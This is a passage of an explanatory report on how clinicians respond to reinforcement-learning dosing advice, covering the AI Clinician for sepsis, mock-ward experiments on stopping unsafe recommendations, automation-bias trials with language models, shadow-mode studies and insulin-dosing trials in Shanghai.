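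Another approach is to distil the policy into a short decision tree. The developers record what the full policy recommends for past patients, then train a small tree to give the same recommendations. The tree might split first on whether blood pressure is below a certain level, then on whether lactate is raised, then on how much fluid the patient has already had. A doctor can read the whole path to a recommendation and object to a particular step, such as recommending a vasopressor without checking how much fluid the patient has had.

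A short tree has to leave out much of the full policy's detail. Three yes-or-no questions in a row lead to at most eight endings, so each ending has to cover an average of about 94 of the AI Clinician's 750 states. Developers can measure how often the tree agrees with the full policy, but even if agreement is high overall, the two may differ in the rare cases where doctors most need an explanation. If the hospital uses the full policy for recommendations and the tree only to explain them, doctors will sometimes read a rule that the system did not follow. Using the tree itself to make recommendations avoids this, but developers then have to estimate its value separately because it is a different policy. A readable rule can still be wrong, since any bias in the original policy carries over to the tree.

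Sivaraman and colleagues suggest changes based more directly on how clinicians used the advice. The system could compare starting fluid and a vasopressor at the same time with starting fluid first and adding the vasopressor later. It could also recommend a general strategy, such as fluid without a vasopressor, and give an exact dose only when the dose is known to affect survival. Clinicians could then challenge the part of the advice they doubted and keep the rest.

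None of the sepsis experiments with clinicians tested a decision-point display or a distilled tree, so the argument for both is based on their design. The closest tool clinicians have tried is the ranked chart, which drew its values only from treatments with more than five past examples and showed how common each treatment was.

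## Do doctors stop unsafe recommendations?

A policy learned from past records will sometimes recommend a dangerous dose, so patients' safety depends partly on whether doctors refuse it. The main evidence comes from the mock-ward experiment that Festor and colleagues published in February 2025. The 38 ICU doctors saw 152 safe and 76 unsafe recommendations, all of which the researchers had made up. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

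*Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier preprint containing most of these results. A workshop paper, *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, appears to describe the same experiment, and the eye-tracking study used half of the same doctors. These publications therefore count as one piece of evidence.

### Which doses count as unsafe

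Some doses are plainly bad even when the best dose is unknown. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards from expert opinion and earlier research, then checked the AI Clinician against them. Each hazard combines a patient's condition with a dose. The table gives pressures in mm Hg. Blood pressure is the average over a heartbeat, and central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

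| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dose | How often doctors gave it to such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml/h of fluid | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 mcg/kg/min | 2.5% |
| Fluid withheld | Blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 54% |
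| Too much fluid | Blood pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml/h | 37% |

The last column, from the Boston records, shows how hard it is to define danger by thresholds. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. Some of these decisions were probably mistakes, but others were deliberate. For example, a dying patient may have chosen comfort over treatment, and some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

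About 2.2% of the doctors' decisions met at least one of the four definitions of a hazardous decision, compared with about 2.0% of the AI Clinician's recommendations. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, and its hazardous recommendations fell from 20,079 to 18,929, out of 984,269. Someone therefore still needs to catch hazardous recommendations after retraining of this kind.

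In the simulation, the researchers again used extreme under- and overdoses, but fitted them to each patient. The unsafe recommendation was too little vasopressor for three of the six patients and too much for the other three. One patient, a 63-year-old man recovering from surgery on a perforated colon, was on a high and rising dose of noradrenaline, and the unsafe recommendation was to stop it completely. Another, an 84-year-old woman with a urinary infection, probably needed a small dose of vasopressor, and the unsafe recommendation was a large one.

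The researchers designed the unsafe doses so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensive-care doctors checked the cases. The experiment therefore tests whether individual doctors agree with the panel about extreme doses, so a high stop rate is partly built in. Given this design, it is surprising that doctors did not stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations.

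### What it meant to stop a recommendation

After each doctor saw the AI's recommended doses and prescribed a second time, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop those doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They asked separately how much the doctor agreed with the doses, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it unsafe.

Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and about 44 of the 152 safe ones (21% to 37%). Both intervals are probably a little too narrow because each doctor gave several of the answers, but chance can't explain a gap of 54 percentage points.

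Doctors may have stopped so many safe recommendations partly because they differ widely in the doses they choose themselves, so a dose that one doctor finds sensible will look wrong to another. The wording of the question may also have contributed. Before the experiment, the researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients. A doctor could reasonably refuse to let such a system run a drug pump by itself, whatever dose it chose.

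That reluctance would raise both stop rates. Suppose doctors would have stopped 29% of all recommendations regardless of the dose. Then out of every 100 unsafe recommendations, they would have stopped 29 anyway, and the danger of the dose made them stop 54 of the other 71, or about three quarters. This is a lower estimate of how well doctors recognise a dangerous dose than 83%.

About a fifth of the doctors had been involved in AI research, and this made no detectable difference to how often they missed unsafe recommendations. The doctors who missed the most tended to have chosen first doses further from the group's average, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

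### Asking for help

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports a higher figure for unsafe recommendations, with clinicians rejecting 92% of them and 29% of safe ones. The 92% includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if the doctor was already senior) instead of stopping the recommendation, while the 29% includes only stops.

The comparison is therefore uneven. Doctors asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the share they either stopped or asked for help with must be between 36% and 65%. If asking for help was unrelated to stopping, that share would be about 55%. The gap between safe and unsafe recommendations is much smaller when both figures include requests for help.

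Doctors stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with another seven, for a total of 70 (92%). They let the other six through without asking anyone.

Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected those seven. That seems reasonable if the colleague assesses the patient independently. Senior doctors in the experiment stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, and at that rate they would have caught about six of the seven. But no senior colleague came to the mock ward, so we don't know how one would have responded after hearing that the bedside doctor was willing to let the dose run.

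Noradrenaline acts within minutes, so the delay also matters when a doctor asks for help but says not to stop the machine. The patient receives the dose until somebody arrives.

Many of the requests also had little to do with the AI. Doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, presumably because the patients were difficult to treat. The rate rose to 57% after unsafe advice (p = 0.016), while the small fall to 36% after safe advice could be chance. Unsafe advice seems to have prompted some doctors to seek a second opinion, which is useful, but the 92% also counts requests that doctors would have made anyway.

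Asking for help can be a sign that the unsafe dose has influenced the doctor. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors whose prescriptions moved most after unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked. For the 84-year-old woman, the unsafe recommendation shifted vasopressor doses in the whole group, but no shift was apparent among the doctors who hadn't asked for help. That subgroup is smaller, so a real shift would also be harder to detect. Still, the pattern suggests that some doctors were moving towards a dangerous dose and knew they were unsure about it.

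### Junior and senior doctors

Festor and colleagues counted doctors with less than five years in intensive care as junior. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%. These rates don't quite fit the overall rate of 83%, which should lie between them. About 55% of the doctors were senior, or 21 of 38, so juniors most likely stopped 27 of 34 unsafe recommendations and seniors 35 of 42. The total would then be 62 of 76, or 82%, which is one decision short of 83% and changes nothing important.

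The paper describes a non-significant trend for juniors to stop fewer unsafe recommendations than seniors, with a p-value of 0.11. But juniors stopped 27 of 34 and seniors 35 of 42, and a simple comparison of those proportions gives a p-value of about 0.66, which is hardly a trend. The four-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so juniors could be considerably worse than seniors at recognising a dangerous dose, or somewhat better.

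Juniors and seniors differed much more clearly in how often they asked for help. Juniors asked in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. Festor and colleagues reported 65% and 25% in the preprint, which fit better with the overall rate of about 43% after advice. In both versions, juniors asked about two and a half times as often as seniors.

If escalations count, juniors dealt with 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors with 91%. Juniors may therefore be as safe as seniors, but only if a senior is available every time, which would be hard to arrange at night. Seniors who miss a dangerous dose are less likely than juniors to have asked anyone who might notice it.

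Experience mattered more among the radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but wrong suggestions still misled many of the very experienced ones. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers first showed them ten correct suggestions in a row to make the system look reliable, then introduced errors at a rate of 12 in 40. The ICU doctors could be shown an unsafe dose as early as their second patient, so they had less time to come to trust the system.

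Less experienced doctors may also have more to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers removed much of the benefit. A hospital that gives a system only to senior doctors might therefore avoid some errors but withhold it from the doctors it could help most.

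### When a colleague argues for the AI

Doctors in intensive care rarely decide alone, and their colleagues may also have opinions about the AI. For one of the two unsafe recommendations each doctor received, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. The arguments concerned the technology's benefits, its limitations and the legal position.

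Thirty-six of the 38 doctors did not change their minds. The other two, both juniors, had wanted to stop an unsafe recommendation but then agreed to let it go ahead.

Two in 38 is 5%, but the uncertainty is large. The published interval for the share who stood firm runs from 87% to an impossible 103%, because the approximation behind it is unreliable with so few cases. An exact calculation gives a range of about 1% to 18% for the share persuaded. The relevant group is also smaller than 38, since the nurse could only persuade doctors to continue a dose if they had decided to stop it. Probably about 13 of the 17 juniors had decided to stop. Two in 13 would be worrying if a larger sample showed a similar rate.

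The nurse challenged doctors whichever decision they had made, but in this small sample, no doctor who had accepted an unsafe dose changed their mind and stopped it. The only changes were from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting one.

Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the points the nurse raised could have prevented this. It might have, but they didn't test one. The legal point also has no reassuring answer. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that doctors are likely to be held legally responsible for a system's recommendation without enough understanding of it or control over it. A doctor who gives way to a colleague's enthusiasm for the AI may still be legally responsible for the dose.

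The experiment also gave the nurse an unusual role. ICU doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and nurses adjust the drug to reach it. A real nurse would therefore often be the one to object to an extreme dose, and that objection could save a patient whose doctor has accepted bad advice. But a consultant who favoured the AI might sway a junior more easily than a nurse reading from a script would.

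### Doses move even when doctors reject the advice

A doctor can refuse a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues compared how far prescriptions moved after each kind of advice:

| Average change in dose | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, ml/h | 80 | 40 |
| Vasopressor, mcg/kg/min | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper describes a "reduced influence of unsafe recommendations" and suggests that doctors discounted these because they were so far from usual practice. That fits the fluid doses, which moved half as far after unsafe recommendations as after safe ones, but not the vasopressor doses, which moved eight times as far. One of the simulated patients, a 33-year-old woman with infected and leaking heart valves, was on 0.04 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline. An increase of 0.08 would triple her dose, and the extra resistance in her blood vessels could push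 more blood back through the damaged valves and into her lungs.

The weight of advice was similar for safe and unsafe recommendations, even though doctors changed vasopressor doses more after unsafe ones. These findings are compatible because the unsafe recommendations were mostly about vasopressors, so doctors closed a similar fraction of a larger gap between their own dose and the recommended one. Together, the results don't support the claim that unsafe advice had less influence. Unsafe advice had less effect on fluid and more on the vasopressor, the faster-acting of the two treatments.

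Doctors stopped 83% of these recommendations but still moved the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08. There are two possible explanations, and the average alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Perhaps only the doctors who accepted the advice changed the dose. They would then have moved it by about 0.47 each (0.08 / 0.17), which is a huge change but possible if they adopted extreme doses in full. Or perhaps many doctors rejected the recommendation but moved slightly towards it, for example by going from 0.10 to 0.18 after rejecting 0.60.

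The second possibility is the bigger problem for safety because the stop rate would miss it. A doctor who moves slightly towards an overdose still counts as having caught the error. It would be better to measure how many final prescriptions were unsafe and compare that with how many of the doctors' first prescriptions were.

### How often a stop would be justified

In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. A usable system would have to do much better. The 2022 safety check found a hazard in about 2% of the AI Clinician's recommendations, so suppose that 20 in every 1,000 are unsafe and that doctors stop safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in the experiment:

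| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Stopped | 17 | 284 | 301 |
| Let through | 3 | 696 | 699 |

The share of stops that are justified is

$$\frac{0.83\times0.02}{0.83\times0.02+0.29\times0.98}\approx0.055$$

or about 1 in 18. In the experiment it was about 63 in 107, well over half. The doctors in this calculation are exactly as discerning as the real ones. Their stops are justified less often only because there are fewer unsafe recommendations to stop.

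The check still helps a lot. Only 0.5% of the recommendations that doctors let through are unsafe, compared with 2% of all those the system made. But in a unit with ten sepsis patients who each get a new recommendation every four hours, the system would make 1,000 recommendations in about 17 days. Doctors would stop about 17 safe recommendations a day and let an unsafe one through roughly every five days.

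Those 17 unnecessary stops could do harm if the doctor gives a worse dose instead. Doctors' own decisions met the 2022 hazard definitions about 2.2% of the time. If that rate applied to the 284 doses they chose in place of safe recommendations, about six would be hazardous, twice as many as the three unsafe recommendations they let through. This estimate is crude, but it does show that rejecting a recommendation isn't automatically safe. It is crude because the panel's idea of an unsafe dose differed from the 2022 thresholds, and because a doctor who has just seen a sensible dose may be less likely to choose a hazardous one.

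The stop rates would probably change too. Doctors who found that 17 out of 18 of their stops were unnecessary might learn to trust the system more. If they came to stop only 10% of safe recommendations and 60% of unsafe ones, they would stop 98 safe recommendations instead of 284, and 1 stop in 9 would be justified. But they would also let through eight unsafe recommendations instead of three.

### Errors that look ordinary

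The experiment used extreme doses because researchers can't easily prove that a moderate dose is wrong for a patient. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this choice could have led them to overestimate how often doctors stop unsafe advice.

A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose each doctor has a preferred dose, these preferences follow a bell curve, and a doctor stops any recommendation that is more than a certain distance from their own preference. For doctors to stop 29% of recommendations at the centre of the curve, that distance has to be 1.06 standard deviations. For them to stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, the unsafe dose has to be about two standard deviations from the centre. The model then predicts what happens with smaller errors:

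| Distance of the recommended dose from the doctors' average | Share of doctors who stop it |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| A quarter of the unsafe distance | 35% |
| Half the unsafe distance | 50% |
| The full unsafe distance | 83% |

Doctors in this model would stop an error a quarter of the size barely more often than they would stop a sensible dose. The exact percentages don't mean much, because in reality there are two drugs and doctors also look at the patient. But the general problem is hard to avoid when doctors disagree widely, because some good doctors would choose a moderately wrong dose themselves.

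Moderate errors do less harm each time, but they can add up. An extra 50 ml/h of fluid doesn't look alarming. If doctors accept it at every decision for two days, the patient gets an extra 2.4 litres.

A dose can also be ordinary but wrong for the patient. The AI Clinician's recommendation for the woman recovering from heart bypass surgery was equivalent to 212 ml/h of fluid and 0.13 mcg/kg/min of vasopressor. Neither dose reaches the 2022 thresholds for too much fluid or too much vasopressor, so the recommendation would not have met any of the four hazard definitions. A doctor had to know about the operation and the fluid in her lungs to recognise the mistake.

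In the mock ward, doctors did not look significantly longer at the chart, the monitor or the patient when the advice was unsafe, though the eye-tracking sample was too small to rule out a moderate increase. Still, many seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from the numbers alone. Doctors can catch an extreme overdose this way, but they have no reason to recheck the chart when an unsafe dose looks ordinary.

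A computer could block many of the extreme doses with a fixed limit, such as a maximum of 0.65 mcg/kg/min of vasopressor when blood pressure is already high. Doctors are most needed for errors that no simple limit can catch, but the experiment did not include any.

Festor and colleagues describe a further difficulty with RL systems, which they call a "mysterious oracle dilemma". If the AI finds a better dose, that dose will also look unusual, and doctors who stop any dose far from their own practice will stop it along with the overdoses. Since every unsafe dose in the experiment was unusual, we can't tell whether the doctors were recognising danger or rejecting unfamiliar advice. To separate the two, researchers would need unusual doses that are known to be good, and they have none for sepsis.

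### Evidence from diagnosis

In diagnosis, researchers can plant less obvious errors because they know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and inserted errors in three of the six cases for the other half. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

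Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference in the other three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis.

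The trial's paper concludes that the errors caused automation bias. But every physician could get advice, so the trial had no unaided group for comparison. The control group may have scored higher partly because correct advice helped them, in which case some of the 14-point difference reflects the loss of that help rather than harm from the errors. The experiment on antidepressants did measure unaided choices and found that wrong advice caused harm, so it is reasonable to suspect some harm here too.

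Clinicians also find systematic errors hard to resist. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians were less accurate with predictions from a deliberately biased AI (61.7%) than without them. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against a flawed system.

Warnings may help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its recommendations again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which combined the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians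 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A similar warning for doses would be harder to build, because three RL systems trained on the same hospital records could learn the same misleading pattern and agree on a bad dose.

The finding most likely to carry over to dosing is that training and the freedom to ignore the advice don't fully protect doctors from plausible errors. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because a language model's written reasons can make a wrong diagnosis sound convincing, while the AI Clinician shows two numbers. A wrong diagnosis can also mislead doctors for days, whereas they can tell from blood pressure within minutes whether a vasopressor dose is far too high or too low. Too much fluid is harder to correct, because a doctor can't quickly remove it once it has collected in the lungs.

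Doctors can also partly follow a recommended dose, which is rarely possible with a diagnosis such as pneumonia. A doctor who rejects a bad dose can still prescribe something closer to it than they otherwise would have. Festor and colleagues gave doctors some protection against this by having them choose a dose before they saw the AI's. A system that displays its recommendation as soon as the doctor opens the patient's record would remove that protection, because the doctor would have no earlier dose of their own to compare it with.

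## Do doctors behave the same way with real patients?

No patient could come to harm in any of the sepsis experiments. Doctors in the mock ward examined a mannequin, chose doses for the next hour and moved on to the next case. A doctor in a real unit looks after several patients at once, sees them again a few hours later and is responsible for what happens to them. Some of these differences would probably make doctors follow an RL system more closely, and others less closely.

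### What the experiments left out

Festor and colleagues put their doctors under no time pressure and allowed about seven minutes per patient. Doctors in the on-screen experiment took about 80 seconds per case. Suppose a unit has ten patients with sepsis and the system makes a recommendation for each every four hours, or 60 a day. Reviewing them all would take seven hours of doctors' time a day at seven minutes each, or 80 minutes at 80 seconds each. Doctors who already know their patients would need less time, but they would be very unlikely to study every recommendation as carefully as the volunteers did.

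A doctor in a hurry can save time by ignoring the recommendation or by accepting it, so time pressure could raise or lower the acceptance rate. Hurried doctors would probably still stop most extreme doses but miss more of the errors that look normal, because those take longer to spot.

The volunteers also never saw whether a dose worked. Festor and colleagues asked for one decision per patient because following each patient through several decisions would have multiplied the number of possible scenarios. At the bedside, a doctor can try an unfamiliar vasopressor dose, watch the blood pressure and reverse the decision within minutes. That should make doctors more willing to try unusual advice and limit the harm when the advice is bad. Blood pressure is a less reliable guide for fluid, which may raise it now and collect in the lungs later, so a doctor watching the monitor could learn to trust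 a system that recommends too much.

Nurses would weaken the system's influence on vasopressor doses, because they adjust the drug to reach the doctor's blood pressure target. Suppose the system recommends 0.25 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline and the doctor agrees, but 0.15 is enough to reach the target. The nurse will turn the drug down to 0.15 unless the doctor has also raised the target. This protects the patient from an overdose, but would also cancel a higher dose that was better. Festor and colleagues defend asking doctors for exact doses by arguing that RL systems recommend exact doses, so doctors who use these systems will have to respond to them.

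Doctors treating real patients can also choose other treatments. Many sedatives lower blood pressure, for example, so a doctor who dislikes a recommendation to raise the vasopressor dose might reduce the sedation instead. Doctors in the mock ward couldn't change the sedation or the antibiotics, so they could act on a change of mind only by adjusting fluid or vasopressors. This may have made the advice look more influential than it would be on a real ward. Examining a real patient and using advanced heart monitoring would also give doctors better reasons to depart from the recommended dose.

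The effect of legal responsibility is harder to predict. A doctor who expects to be blamed for a bad outcome has a reason to stick to usual practice when the system recommends an unusual treatment. But once a hospital has approved the system, a doctor may find a bad outcome harder to defend after overriding a recommendation than after following it. The effect will depend on what the hospital and the courts treat as normal.

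The doctors also knew that researchers were watching them. They wore eye-tracking glasses wired to a laptop in a backpack while a researcher wrote down their answers. People tend to be more careful under observation, so doctors on an ordinary night shift might stop a smaller share of unsafe doses than the 83% stopped in the experiment.

### Who volunteered

Festor and colleagues recruited whichever doctors were available, partly by advertising at one National Health Service (NHS) trust, which runs public hospitals in England, and paid them for about an hour of their time. Doctors who take part in an experiment on AI are probably more curious about it than their colleagues, so the results could overstate how readily ICU doctors change their doses. This bias may be small, because enthusiasm for AI hardly predicted how close the 86 doctors in the on-screen experiment came to the recommended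 doses.

The narrow range of hospitals may matter more. One London group ran the on-screen experiment, the mock ward and the interviews about the AI Clinician. Carnegie Mellon University ran the think-aloud study with the University of Pittsburgh and its affiliated hospital system, UPMC, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*. Doctors pick up local habits about fluid and vasopressors. In a unit that already starts vasopressors early, the AI Clinician's advice would look less strange and doctors would have less reason to override it.

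### The AI Clinician in shadow mode

Before doctors see a system's advice, a hospital can run the system in "shadow mode", where its recommendations for real patients are hidden from the doctors treating them. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the registry entry for study NCT05287477, describes such a test in two NHS trusts. Version 1.1 of the protocol, Imperial's *AI Clinician XP1*, is dated March 2022.

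The software reads patients' electronic records and calculates doses. Off-duty senior ICU doctors then review batches of these patients' data with the identities removed. Each doctor states what fluid and vasopressor rates they would give, sees the AI's doses, and then states again what rates they would give. They also score the AI's doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers separately record what the patient received, how the patient's organs were functioning each hour and whether the patient died.

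Many of the planned measurements are technical, such as how much of the necessary data is available around the clock, how long the system takes to respond and how often it freezes. These also affect safety. A missing or outdated laboratory result could cause the system to assign a patient to the wrong state, and a doctor who saw only the recommended dose could not tell.

Hiding the advice also prevents the doctor and the system from influencing each other, so any matching doses are ones the doctor would have chosen anyway. Researchers can use this level of agreement as a baseline for judging how much the advice increases agreement once doctors can see it. The reviewers' two sets of doses also let researchers calculate weight of advice for current British patients instead of Boston patients from 2001 to 2012.

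Shadow mode can't provide an acceptance rate, however, because the doctors responsible for the patients never see the recommendations. The reviewers do, but they can't examine the patient, nobody interrupts them, and the patient won't receive the dose they choose. They may behave more like the doctors in the on-screen experiment than like a doctor on duty.

Researchers also can't use a hidden system to test whether its policy works as a sequence of treatments. If the AI recommends a vasopressor at noon but the duty doctor gives fluid, the AI's four o'clock recommendation is for a patient who has had fluid. Researchers can compare single decisions this way for months without seeing what happens to a patient who gets the recommended treatment all day.

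Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, an official summary of the research, dates the ethics committee's opinion to January 2022 and gives a planned duration of about 19 months. One copy of the registry entry lists the study as recruiting, with a target of only 15 participants. Another lists its status as unknown, a label registries use when a sponsor has stopped updating an entry. The study appears to have no published results.

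The same team planned a second study in which doctors would see the advice. The study's registry entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, refers to the shadow-mode tests in the past tense but gives no findings from them. The AI Clinician would run on dedicated bedside computers in four units, for patients whose sepsis had begun within the past 24 hours. ICU doctors would say whether the AI's dose looked right, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it.

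These answers would give the first acceptance rate for the AI Clinician on real wards, although a doctor's stated intention may differ from what the patient gets. The planned measurements don't include the dose the doctor had in mind before seeing the recommendation, so researchers couldn't calculate weight of advice. A 2025 copy of the entry listed the study as not yet recruiting, and no acceptance or override rate from live use of the AI Clinician seems to exist.

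### Insulin on a diabetes ward

Doctors have used RL advice on real patients in a less urgent area of medicine. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai to develop and test a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

The system has two parts. A patient model predicts how blood glucose will respond to a dose, and a policy learns to choose doses by practising on that model as well as on past records. The AI Clinician gets its only reward at the end of a patient's record, whereas this system gets a score between −1 and 1 for each glucose reading. Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate doctors. Training minimises a total loss (a measure of error) with three terms:

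$$L=L_{\text{records}}+\varepsilon_1L_{\text{simulated}}+\varepsilon_2L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first two terms push the policy towards doses that lead to good glucose readings, in the records and in the patient model. The third, the imitation term, penalises the policy for recommending doses that differ from the doctor's. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the weights of the second and third terms. Wang and colleagues added the imitation term to keep doses within a reasonable range, and it worked. On test records from the development hospitals, the recommended doses were within 1.1 units of the doctors' doses on average.

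In May 2022, three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the system's plans at the bedside of 20 patients. At first they called about 70% acceptable but adopted fewer. After working with the system for at least two weeks, they repeated the review and adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues report an increase of 31.25%, so the first adoption rate was about 46% if they mean percentage points, or about 59% if they mean a relative increase.

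The researchers then ran a trial with 16 patients, each treated for up to five days. The physician in charge confirmed the insulin doses twice a day and could adopt or reject each recommendation. Physicians adopted 90.2% of them. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l, and no patient had a dangerously low reading that needed treatment. The trial had no comparison group, so some of this improvement might have happened with ordinary hospital care.

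In a larger trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying, Fan and colleagues from the same group randomised 149 patients in three Shanghai hospitals to insulin doses from either an AI system or senior endocrinologists. Physicians reviewed the AI's doses on their morning rounds. Ying and colleagues call the system "AI-based" and don't specify RL, but they describe developing it in a way that matches the earlier work, so it is probably a version of the same system.

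| Study | When | Patients given the system's doses | Recommendations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside review | May 2022, then repeated | 20 | 77.5% at the repeat |
| Trial without a comparison group | June to October 2022 | 16 | 90.2% |
| Randomised trial | October 2021 to September 2022 | 75 | 98.9% (752 of 760) |

Only the bedside review followed the same doctors over time, so differences between the studies in the last column don't establish that trust grew. The randomised trial also began before the other two studies, even though its results came out last. If the doctors in the bedside review saw the same plans on both occasions, their opinion of the recommendations had improved but the recommendations themselves had not. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to increasing trust, but the review had only three doctors and no comparison group, so the rise could also reflect a wish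 to help the project.

### Why doctors accepted nearly every insulin dose

The simplest explanation is that the doses were good. In a blinded comparison by Wang and colleagues, specialists preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. In the randomised trial, patients given the AI's doses spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients given senior doctors' doses. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough for Ying and colleagues to conclude that the AI's doses were not meaningfully worse.

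Doctors could also check the advice in a way that ICU doctors can't. Insulin dosing has clear targets and published rules, such as adding 4 units when the relevant glucose reading is between 140 and 179 mg/dl. A doctor can compare the recommended dose with the rule, then see from the next readings whether the dose was about right. The trials also excluded patients with acute complications or planned surgery, so the sudden changes that make sepsis doses hard to judge were less likely.

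Because the system learned to imitate doctors, many of the adopted doses may have been close to what the physician would have prescribed anyway. Neither adoption rate shows how often the system changed a physician's decision. The small trial's software also offered only "adopt" or "reject", so a physician who wanted one unit less had to reject the dose or adopt it unchanged. Many ICU clinicians in the think-aloud study kept part of a recommendation and changed the rest, which software with only those two options would not have recorded.

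The trials encouraged physicians to accept the AI's doses. Physicians knew that their patients were there to receive those doses, and every rejection made the study a poorer test of the system. A doctor using the same software outside a trial would have less reason to accept a dose they slightly disliked.

The physicians adopted 98.9% of the recommendations, but these trials didn't include deliberately unsafe doses, so that rate doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught one. They rejected eight recommendations, so they stopped at most eight bad ones. There may have been few to stop, since no patient in either group had severe low blood sugar. But if the system developed a fault, a doctor who had approved the previous hundred doses might approve an unsafe one just as quickly.

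### Alert fatigue

Older prescribing software shows that repetition can also have the opposite effect. Many hospital systems display an alert when a doctor orders a drug that might interact with another or harm the patient. *Learning from Disagreement* cites a systematic review in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. It also cites research that links workload and repeated exposure to alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to frequent warnings.

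A doctor who sees twenty irrelevant alerts in a shift learns that dismissing them does no harm, and may then dismiss one that matters. An RL system could produce the same habit if it kept recommending 75 ml of fluid to doctors who found that amount absurd. But the override percentages for alerts don't apply to dose recommendations, because an alert interrupts a prescription the doctor has already chosen, whereas a recommended dose can save the doctor some work. A high override rate may also mean that most of the alerts were useless.

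Repetition could therefore lead doctors to stop reading a dosing system's recommendations closely and either dismiss or approve them all, probably depending on whether its early advice seemed sensible. Approving everything lets patients benefit from good recommendations but also exposes them to harm from bad ones, whereas dismissing everything prevents both. *Learning from Disagreement* gives the hypothetical example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations out of habit, so that their agreement is almost no evidence of whether any of them was right.

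An experiment with six patients in under an hour is too short to show whether doctors develop a habit of accepting or dismissing the advice. The only evidence here about repeated exposure to RL advice comes from the two-week interval in Shanghai, over which the doctors became more accepting. In sepsis, doctors disagree more with the recommendations and can't check them as easily, so they could become less accepting over time.

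### Ventilators, blood thinners and other uses

We found no data on how often doctors treating real patients accept RL advice on ventilation or on anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes EZ-Vent, which recommends ventilator settings such as the oxygen level and the size of each breath. Its developers trained it on more than 26,000 ventilated patients' records and estimated its benefit from other past records, so no doctor had to decide whether to follow its recommendations.

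*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, mentions anticoagulant dosing only as a potential use of RL and calls for tests on new patients before deployment. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* said in 2024 that RL as a bedside aid in intensive care was "still a long way off".

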